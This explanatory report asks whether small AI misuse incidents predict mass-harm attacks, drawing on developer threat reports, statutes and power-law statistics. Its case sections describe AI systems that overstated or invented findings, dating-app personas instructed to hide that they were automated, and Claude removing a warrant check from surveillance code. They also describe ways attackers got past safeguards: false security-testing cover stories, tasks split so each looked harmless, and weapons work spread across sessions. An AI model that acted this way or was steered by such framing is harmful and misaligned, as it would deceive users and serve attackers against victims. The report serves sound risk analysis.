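# Do small AI misuse incidents foreshadow mass-harm attacks?

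## The question and its terms

AI misuse can cause harm on very different scales. A fraud gang might use a chatbot to write its messages and take a few thousand dollars from each victim. A hypothetical group of attackers might get a model's help with a chemical or biological weapon, release it in a crowded place and kill hundreds of people. The question is whether incidents like the fraud can help us estimate the chance of such an attack. Forecasters, AI developers and legislators all need an answer, and legislators have begun to demand incident reports partly in the hope of early warning.

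A fraud gang and a group planning a toxic release might use the same model and get past the same safeguards, which is one reason to think small incidents foreshadow mass-harm attacks. But the two groups have different aims, and a toxic release takes materials, practical skill and a willingness to kill, none of which fraud requires.

### Misuse, capability and uplift

Misuse is harm, or an attempt at harm, that a person or organisation directs and an AI system assists. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines misuse risk in nearly the same way. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which only the user intends harm. It classes a system that its developer built to do harm, such as an app for making fake nude images of real people, as "harm by design". The wider definition covers both because, as Hoffmann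 notes, outsiders generally cannot see which model a harmful tool runs on, so they often cannot tell whether someone used an ordinary model to do harm or built a malicious one.

Incidents in which AI agents acted without a malicious user do not count as misuse, because they involve no attacker whose aims, money or skill could grow into something worse. One example is the July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents.

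Capability is what a model can do, and uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. A very capable model still gives little uplift to an expert who already knows the answer, or to an amateur who has no laboratory. Developers mix the two notions when they set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compare two of these thresholds for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the finding and exploiting of useful software flaws, regardless of what attackers could already do unaided. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold depends on uplift, since the model must add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The same model can therefore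 meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting DeepMind's.

To put a number on uplift, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Uplift is the difference between the product of attempts, success rate and harm per success with AI and without it. In an invented example, a gang sends 10,000 scam messages a year, succeeds once in a thousand and steals $2,000 each time, for a total of $20,000. A chatbot lets it send 50,000 messages and succeed twice in a thousand, which raises the total to $200,000. AI has multiplied the yearly harm by ten, but the largest single loss is still $2,000.

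Anterola and colleagues assume something similar in their main calculations for cyber risk. They let AI raise the number of attempts and, for some types of attack, the success rate, but they hold the harm per success fixed. That may be a fair way to estimate the risk from ordinary cybercrime, but it leaves out the possibility that AI raises the damage a single success can do, which matters most for mass harm. Their general formula allows for this, but somebody would have to supply the numbers.

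### Severity and the legal line for mass harm

Severity is the harm that one incident does, counted in deaths, injuries or money. It is easy to confuse with total harm. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. Those losses came from 859,532 complaints, an average of about $19,000 each, so the total could have built up without any one incident near a billion dollars.

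Mass-harm misuse is misuse that, in one incident, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. These thresholds come from two state laws on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted on 29 September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident (section 22757.11, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures (New York State Legislature, *§ 1420. Definitions*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes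 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, that version brought some key definitions into line with California's.

Short summaries of these laws tend to omit that serious injuries count as well as deaths. The synopsis in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, gives the threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". Under both statutes, an attack that seriously injured sixty people and killed nobody could also reach the threshold. Neither state counts a fall in share prices as property damage, according to the same analysis (for California) and New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* (for New York).

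The threshold of more than 50 people is a legislative choice. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An attack with 51 victims is not different in kind from one with 50, and any conclusion that depended on the exact number would deserve suspicion.

This report takes only the numbers from the statutes, because the rest of the legal definition fits misuse badly. The statutes also require the incident to involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user. A hacker who steered a model step by step through a two-billion-dollar attack on a power company would fall outside the cyberattack clause because a human was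 supervising, even though the attack would plainly be mass-harm misuse. Both laws also cover only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, but criminals can use smaller ones. Legislators did exclude risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, which matches the idea of uplift.

The reporting duties in these laws will not capture much minor misuse either. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, tampering with or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control that does the same, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Fraud committed with a chatbot fits none of these categories. Any early warning from small misuse incidents will therefore have to come from other sources, such as developers' voluntary reports,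 the press or the police.

### Step, symptom and draw

A small event can foreshadow a large one in three ways.

A small incident can be a *step* towards the large event, because the same actor or tool becomes more capable. An example is a burglar who starts with garden sheds and moves up to a jeweller's shop. The AI counterpart would be a gang that spends its takings from fraud on better tools and then extorts hospitals.

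A small incident can be a *symptom* of a cause it shares with a mass-harm attack, such as a capability or a weak defence. Faulty wiring, for example, can make the lights in a house flicker for weeks before it starts a fire. Similarly, a user who gets a model to write a fake bank page may have found a gap in its safeguards that would also let through much more harmful requests.

A small event can also be a *draw* from the same statistical distribution as a large one. A hydrologist can use forty years of ordinary river levels to estimate how high the water will rise once in a century, even though ordinary floods don't cause the extreme one. If the sizes of AI misuse incidents follow a regular pattern (a power law is the usual candidate), we can use the number of small incidents to estimate how often to expect large ones.

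The practical difference is in what preventing the small event achieves. Arresting a shed burglar makes the jeweller he might rob next safer. Changing a flickering bulb doesn't stop the house from burning down, because the wiring is still bad. Holding back one spring flood doesn't change the chance of a great flood. Similarly, a developer that bans a fraud gang's accounts may have headed off something larger, may have removed a symptom and left the gap open, or may have changed one entry in the incident record without changing the risk of a larger attack.

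Each of the three also needs its own evidence. Showing that small crimes are steps requires following the same actors over time. Showing that they are symptoms requires knowing how both kinds of event come about. The argument that they are draws requires a long and fairly complete count of events. It also assumes that one process generates events of every size, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

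A precursor is a smaller event that is a step towards a larger one or shares a cause with it, so a mere draw is not a precursor. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the thing it is meant to forecast. A monthly count of incidents could in principle be a leading indicator even if none of the incidents were precursors.

### Heinrich's triangle

Workplace safety experts have faced this problem for most of a century. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published a study of more than 75,000 accident reports. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. The ratio, drawn as a triangle with the major injury at the top, became a standard part of safety training. Managers concluded from it that reducing small accidents would also reduce serious ones.

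*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) separates two claims within the theory. The first is that lower- and higher-severity incidents occur in a triangular ratio, which treats accidents as random draws. The second is that both have similar causes, which makes the small ones symptoms. In his third edition (1950), Heinrich went further and claimed that repeated no-injury incidents inevitably lead to a major one. That sounds like a claim that small incidents are steps toward a large one, although a long enough series of random draws would also eventually include a major incident.

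Minor injuries do outnumber serious ones in most settings, but the ratio varies widely. Frank Bird's analysis of 1.7 million reports in 1966 found ten minor injuries for each serious one. British data from the mid-1990s showed 2,754 minor injuries for each death. In confined spaces such as tanks and tunnels, a 1991 study counted only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death, so nearly half of the people hurt there were hurt badly. An inspector who judged such a site by its minor injuries would have thought it safe. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Heinrich's original files do not exist, so nobody can check his figures. It also reports that he changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why.

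The more damaging objection is that minor and major injuries have different causes. The hazards that strain backs and cut fingers are not the ones that cause explosions. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, says the profession should give up the myth that fewer accidents will bring an equivalent drop in serious injuries. If minor and major injuries had the same causes, they should fall together. In US workers' compensation data published in 2011, claims below $2,000 had fallen by 25%, but claims above $250,000 had fallen by only 9%. By 2010, deaths in oil and gas had not fallen for some five to eight years, while minor accidents had kept falling. Critics of the triangle think it made matters worse because supervisors focused on small accidents and paid less attention to the rare hazards that kill. Both kinds of compensation claim did fall, however, so minor and major injuries may share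 some causes.

Later work on mines supported part of the theory. Yorio and Moore used safety records from more than 25,000 establishments. NIOSH, the US occupational-safety institute, explained in ISHN's *The safety triangle a useful yet complicated theory* that the triangle appeared under some definitions of severity but not others. When the researchers graded injuries by working days lost, the effect weakened steadily as the injuries got milder, but that pattern disappeared when they used the mine regulator's categories. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) reports that lower-severity incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year, with significant caveats. NIOSH still listed the common causes of minor injuries and deaths as a subject for future research.

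So minor events can help predict major ones even before anyone has established why, and the mining data suggest that the more serious minor events are better predictors. It is much less clear that this applies to AI misuse. In a mine, the same workers face small and large hazards in the same tunnels, and a regulator collects the reports. Fraudsters and would-be mass killers are mostly different people, and they choose what harm to aim for, whereas miners don't choose how badly an accident injures them.

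### Two hypotheses

The *steady escalation* hypothesis is that the harm misusers can do increases gradually as AI becomes more capable. If so, small incidents should be followed by medium ones before any cause mass harm. The worst recorded incident should become more severe with each generation of models, and forecasters who track this trend would have some warning.

The rival hypothesis is that severity increases in jumps that minor incidents do not reveal. An attack chain, the sequence of steps from preparation to effect, can fail because a single step is missing. While that step is missing, better models produce more fraud and no catastrophes. A small further gain in capability then supplies the step, and the achievable harm rises sharply, which is called a threshold effect. In terms of the formula above, a type of attack with enormous harm per success has a success rate that stays near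 zero and then suddenly rises. The number of frauds would give almost no indication of when that rise would happen.

Hoffmann drew on more than 200 reviewed cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and checked her categories against a random set of 200. She found that the risk of harm so far correlates only weakly with model capabilities, since many of the cases involve simple single-purpose systems. This seems to count against steady escalation, but her cases include accidents as well as misuse, the database depends on what journalists choose to cover, and records of past harms could not show a future jump.

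That last limitation makes the jump hypothesis hard to test, because the hypothesis is compatible with either few or many minor incidents. It could also be true of some kinds of misuse and not others. For example, extortion of companies might escalate gradually while biological weapons stay out of reach until one particular obstacle is overcome. The strongest evidence against jumps would be a series of medium-sized incidents, each somewhat worse than the last and each traceable to an improvement in the models' capabilities.

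## AI misuse observed so far

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from the companies whose products people have misused. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the longest case studies, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish their own. Outsiders can check only parts of these accounts. Anthropic picks its most notable cases and says they are not typical, so they are better evidence of what misusers have managed to do than of how often they try.

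The cases below begin with scams in which AI supplied little more than words and faces, then move to malware, whole intrusions, and software for weapons. The largest quantified loss from a single incident comes from the first case, even though AI did more of the work in the intrusions. This suggests that harm doesn't simply grow with the amount of work AI does.

### Scams and fake identities

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people's faces and voices) of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers, worth HK$200 million (about $25 million) in total, to accounts that the fraudsters controlled. Hong Kong police announced the case the following month, and Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. The fraudsters used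 AI only to overcome the doubts of the employee, who had suspected that the first email was fake. People chose the target, invented the secret transaction and moved the money.

Most AI-assisted scams on record are less ambitious. Two OpenAI reports describe schemes that people still ran themselves, with help from AI. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. One network practised "pig butchering", in which scammers befriend strangers online, in this case by chatting about golf, and then talk them into fake investments. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a crime network apparently based in Cambodia tried to use AI to make its existing routines faster and less error-prone.

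Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to pose as most of the people users met on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, or about 90 per user. The personas ran without supervision, under instructions never to admit that they were automated. The studio hired real people for live video calls and other tasks that Claude could not do, and included one of them in the feed for every three personas. Users paid to keep talking, but Anthropic gives no figure for their losses.

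The largest sum of money linked to AI misuse so far comes from a North Korean employment scheme. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to win and keep remote programming jobs under false identities. They seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without it, and one asked Claude what a smiley meant. The FBI estimates that such schemes earn the regime hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But that total combines many salaries, and North Korea ran the scheme with trained programmers before it had AI, so nobody knows how much of the money is due to Claude.

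### Writing malware

Anthropic's clearest example of uplift for an unskilled person is a ransomware seller in Britain, whom it tracks as GTG-5004 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"). Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment for the key. The seller advertised on criminal forums from at least January 2025, asking $400 for the basic program, $800 for a kit with a control panel and $1,200 for a tool that hides malicious programs from antivirus software.

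Claude wrote the ransomware's encryption, the code that deletes backup copies and the techniques for evading security software. The seller gave directions, packaged the results and found customers. Anthropic judged that he could not have built or repaired the difficult parts himself. The case is good evidence that AI can replace skill in making ransomware, but it provides no evidence about the damage because Anthropic does not report how many buyers or victims there were.

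The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who already understood how Windows works internally and used Claude to write malware faster. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, within two hours of Claude producing the code. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, which suggests he had begun using the malware on real targets, though someone testing it could also have uploaded it.

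By 2026 attackers were also using AI to find the flaws that malware exploits. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that in May 2026 Google found a criminal group with a zero-day exploit, which is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google believes AI helped to develop the exploit, which bypassed two-factor authentication. The group planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google found the flaw first and worked with the maker to fix it. The exploit did no harm, and nobody knows how much it would have done.

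A group in Changsha, China, went further towards automating this research. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates. Their agents (models that work through many steps with software tools) took apart the code of network equipment, guessed where it was weak, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the equipment in a lab. One such loop produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group targeted about fifty organisations, stealing student records from an education company and citizens' details from a government agency in Southeast Asia. When its members hacked by hand, however, they targeted only victims inside China.

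### From advice to intrusion

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic found a criminal who used Claude Code, its coding agent, to carry out computer break-ins as well as write code for them. The operation, GTG-2002, hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare bodies, emergency services, government offices and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that contained his preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing.

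Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through the 17 victims' networks and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each. The criminal set the aims and ran the extortion. He demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin from each victim, occasionally more, and threatened to publish the data. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

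The criminal could have done more damage. Anthropic's reconstruction of a summary Claude wrote for him after one break-in lists destroying the backups and encrypting the whole network among the things his access made possible. He chose to steal data and ask for money instead, so the size of the harm in this case reflects what he wanted at least as much as what the model could do.

### The GTG-1002 campaign and its critics

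The most debated operation so far is one that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology corporations, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

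The group built scaffolding that split each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless alone, and the operators told Claude they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

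People made the main decisions in those few minutes. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attacking, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. They also had to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The resulting harm was stolen data and access, but no figure is given for either.

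Many security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as server addresses and file fingerprints) that let defenders look for the same intruder on their own networks. Without them, outsiders could not confirm the campaign or its attribution to China. He also expected existing defences to catch the tools involved. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get models to obey them so well when the models frustrated everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get open-weight models regulated out of existence.

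The complaint about missing evidence is still valid for this campaign, because Anthropic did not publish the data behind its 80–90% figure, which it based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. A percentage of "tactical work" is also hard to interpret, since a tool can do most of the work while a person directs it.

Anthropic largely concedes that the techniques were not new. It says the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source hacking tools and used custom code only to connect them to Claude. Anthropic claims instead that it was new for so few people to be able to attack so many targets at once. That can be true even if every technique is old, but it matters much more for the number of attacks than for the damage from each.

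Anthropic benefits when its models seem powerful, and it argues in the same document that defenders need Claude. But it was also admitting that a foreign state had used prompts to get Claude to hack governments. Its commercial interest is a reason to want outside confirmation, and some was available a year later. Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators of compromise for several cases, and other investigators had begun to find similar frameworks in use. This makes the general account of GTG-1002 much more believable, but the campaign's specific numbers still rest on Anthropic's word.

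### Espionage and extortion in 2026

The best-supported case in the September 2026 report is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. Microsoft had independently described one of the operation's methods in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. The hackers broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi, redirected guests' traffic and offered them malware. Microsoft's account is evidence that the hacking happened, but the details of what Claude did come from Anthropic.

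The new element in GTG-20006's operation was the use of AI agents to keep its malware undetected. Security companies normally slow attackers down by publishing a signature for each piece of malware, which forces the attackers to write something else. GTG-20006's agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect its malware. If so, they changed the code, rebuilt it and retested it until nothing detected it, then put it back into service. Other agents registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who responded. The human operators chose the targets and stepped in mostly to adjust the agents' instructions. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can outpace the makers of signatures "at least in theory".

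The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa. This is serious espionage, and the drone secrets could matter on a battlefield, but nobody has traced an injury or a death to the theft.

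Criminals who appear to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts, used Claude for extortion on a wider scale. Anthropic tracks them as GTG-50014. One French-speaking member used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate networks, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. The people set general goals and handled the blackmail, often without understanding the systems they had entered.

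The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems with tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current in customers' home electric-car chargers, which is the closest any of these thefts came to physical equipment. Anthropic reports control of the chargers only as the criminals' claim and gives no total for ransoms paid.

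Even a single activist could now run a campaign of this kind. In the spring of 2026, one French speaker used Claude, through stolen access keys, to attack 42 European political parties, media outlets, think-tanks and their suppliers, and got inside at least 14. The activist took data that included about 140,000 records showing people's political opinions, then built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name.

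These operations were broader than GTG-2002 a year earlier, reaching many more victims through each break-in. Anthropic warns that autonomy and harm are separate, since a human directed every step in several of its most serious cases. It says AI has cut the labour and skill each campaign needs but left the potential payoff largely unchanged. In the formula for expected harm, AI has raised the number of attempts, and probably the success rate, much more than the harm per success. A supplier with 200 customers is a partial exception, because one successful break-in there can reach many victims.

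### What other investigators report

OpenAI reports less dramatic misuse than Anthropic does. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, and found that hackers and scammers mostly added AI to their existing methods. CyberScoop also read the October 2025 report as showing that AI sped up established methods. In its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI again stressed that misusers combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models for different stages of an operation. One developer may therefore see only a part that looks harmless.

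Google's reports moved closer to Anthropic's during 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* recounts a Google case from the second quarter of the year. An intruder who had broken into a company's cloud systems used a coding chatbot to build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours.

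On 16 November 2026, Google announced the first attackers it had seen automate both the discovery and the exploitation of software flaws with no human involvement. Kumari describes their system, exploit_agent, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. After a software company released a security update, the agents compared the old and new code to find the flaw it fixed. They then wrote an exploit and could launch it against anyone who hadn't yet updated. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

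Google learned this from a server the attacker had left exposed, which is better evidence than a developer's reading of its own chat logs. The system ran partly on models on the attacker's own machines, which no AI company could have monitored. However, the server's contents show more clearly what the system was built to do than what it did to victims.

The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had used ARTEX, a free AI framework for testing security, since at least August, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Their targets included banks, government bodies, energy companies and healthcare. The FBI said the tool let people with minimal technical expertise attack many organisations at once. Google's analysts noted that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave traces that defenders can spot.

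Several more cases followed in the last three months of 2026:

- In October the security company TrendAI analysed three campaigns, one of which used CyberStrikeAI, another freely available framework, with 44 AI agents against targets in Japan, as reported in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).
- In November Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
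- The same month India's cyber-security agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that abused trusted business routines to trigger unauthorised payments, the subject of The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).
- In December Microsoft linked CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruder accessed subscriber records and planted back doors on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

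AI-assisted hackers had reached critical infrastructure before the Swiss cases. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese group that used Claude for nine months against Vietnam and appeared to have broken into major telecoms providers. Spies often enter such networks to eavesdrop, and causing a blackout would take more than breaking into an operator.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are competitors, and all three sell AI products for defence, so each has a reason to make AI attacks sound alarming. Google launched a new one alongside its November report. They nonetheless agree that attackers are using known methods, which is easier to believe because it makes for worse advertising. None of the operations in Anthropic's September report depended on a technique that defenders had never seen. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, similarly says in Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*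 that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale.

### Weapons software

Anthropic's September 2026 report also contained its first cases of people using Claude to develop conventional weapons. These cases have the most obvious connection to mass casualties, although AI acted less independently in them than in the intrusions.

A group in northern Yemen, GTG-87001, was working on a rocket guided by a phone-class computer, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members used Claude Code in place of software engineers. One copy of Claude wrote guidance code, a second did research and a third reviewed the code. Claude adapted an open-source autopilot to the rocket's computer, tuned the controls and ran flight simulations. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests, but the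 group got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions.

The group itself supplied the rocket, the launch site and the engineering experience, then test-fired the rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group returned to ask Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

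A small freelance team in Russia (GTG-27005) set out in May 2026 to build a swarm of exploding drones. Claude wrote and tested the software that lets the drones share information, steer by camera and decide whether to attack, watch or return. The design allowed a small onboard model to select targets, including people, and to order detonation without human approval. The team trained a separate image-recognition system on combat footage from Ukraine and used a point in the Donetsk region as its demonstration target.

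The developers tested the drone swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that any drone flew with the code. The team claimed to have funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

Two cases from China involved the development of military systems but no known attack. One person, whom Anthropic links to military research institutes, used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and ranking air-defence targets. Partway through, this person changed the default scenario to 12 sites in Taiwan. Another person used Claude to draft a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes.

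In all four, Anthropic found that the users already had expertise in the weapons and access to the hardware. Claude saved them programmers' time. This limits what we can learn from the cases about someone who starts with neither, and the failed rocket test suggests that even people with both can get stuck at the physical stage. The same report also describes five biology cases, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in them intended harm.

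The rocket builders did not start with scams and move on to weapons. The only things they are reported to share with the dating-app studio are a supplier and some ways of evading its rules. Counting scams is therefore the wrong way to estimate the risk from homemade missiles.

### Has any attack met the mass-harm definition?

As of December 2026, no single AI-assisted attack is publicly known to have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion of damage.

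The observed cases fall far short of mass harm on both measures. The Arup fraud took about $25 million, one-fortieth of the financial threshold. Among Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen data from a single victim made the largest ransom demand, between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. None of the hacking or weapons cases above involved a confirmed death.

The two incidents fell short of mass harm for different reasons. The extortionist behind GTG-2002 was already inside healthcare and emergency networks but preferred a ransom to destruction. The Yemeni group wanted a weapon but couldn't make it work. A more capable model might help the group solve that problem. It would do little to change the extortionist's preferences, but it might give the same access to someone who wants to cause destruction.

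The answer on financial harm is less certain than the answer on deaths. Deaths are hard to miss, but the cost of stolen data builds up over years in fraud, lawsuits and repairs, and companies rarely publish it. The ShinyHunters thefts could end up costing much more than any ransom. Investigators may also fail to notice that attackers used AI. The FBI said North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025, and did not mention AI. Attackers can pass the billion-dollar threshold without AI, so the first case labelled "AI-assisted" might be a familiar kind of attack where somebody happens to find the chat logs.

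Some harm on a national scale doesn't register on either measure. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering on a system that lets the state intelligence service monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. At his request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned his account, but the ban did not affect the system, which runs on local models.

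## Severity distributions with heavy tails

Nobody has publicly reported an AI-assisted attack that caused mass harm, so nobody can estimate the frequency of such attacks by counting past cases. The alternative is to treat smaller incidents as draws from the same distribution and extrapolate. Researchers have tried this with terrorist attacks and data breaches, which have longer records than AI misuse. For terrorism, the method gives usable answers, but they depend heavily on one number, and estimating that number well takes hundreds of fairly serious events.

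### Power laws

Adult heights follow a bell curve, so most people are close to the average and nobody is ten times taller. Deaths in terrorist attacks follow a very different pattern. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates the difference using Americans' heights. If they followed a power law with roughly the same average as now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be about 17 centimetres tall.

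Under a power law, the chance that an event reaches size x or more is

P(X ≥ x) = (x / xmin)^−(α−1)

where X is the size of the event, xmin is the smallest size at which the pattern holds, and the exponent α sets how quickly larger events become rarer. If xmin is 10 deaths and α is 2.4, about 4% of the attacks that kill at least 10 people kill at least 100, and about 4% of those kill at least 1,000. Each tenfold increase in size makes an attack about 25 times rarer, wherever on the scale we start. That constant ratio is what allows someone to observe attacks with dozens of victims and estimate the chance of one with thousands.

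*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) explains that small and large earthquakes follow one power law and that fundamentally the same physical processes produce both. The shared processes give seismologists a reason to expect the pattern to continue beyond the largest earthquake on record.

A lower α means a heavier tail. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) shows that the average event size is xmin × (α−1)/(α−2) if α is above 2. With α at 2.4 and xmin at 10, the average attack kills 35 people, although half kill 16 or fewer. If α is 2 or less, the average is infinite. Any real set of events still has a finite average, but it jumps when a much larger event occurs, so it is a poor guide to the next set. The variance is infinite if α is 3 or less, which rules out the usual error margins based on standard deviations.

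Heavy tails also make escalation harder to detect. Steady escalation would make the worst incident on record more severe, but so would an increase in the number of incidents alone. With α at 2.4, ten times as many events typically produce a record about five times as large. A new worst case of AI misuse is therefore weak evidence of escalation unless the analysis accounts for the increase in cases.

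### Terrorist attacks and the size of 9/11

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch used a database of terrorist attacks compiled by the RAND Corporation and a US research institute. It contained 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and June 2006, which killed 4.35 people on average. The largest, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. A power law with an α of 2.38, give or take 0.06, fitted the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. The researchers concluded that very large attacks need no separate kind of explanation, although they accepted that these attacks may look different from smaller ones "from an operational standpoint".

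In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated how likely an attack as deadly as 9/11 had been. Their version of the database ran to the end of 2007 and held 13,274 deadly attacks, of which 994 killed at least 10 people. They removed the New York attack so that it could not influence the estimate, which left the 2007 truck bombings at Sinjar in Iraq, with about 500 deaths, as the largest event. They then drew a random sample from the remaining attacks, fitted α to it and calculated the chance that at least one attack in forty years would kill 2,749 people or more. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average chance was 30%, with a 90% interval of 20 to 41%. When they also estimated xmin from the data, the average rose to 35% and the interval widened to 18 to 67%.

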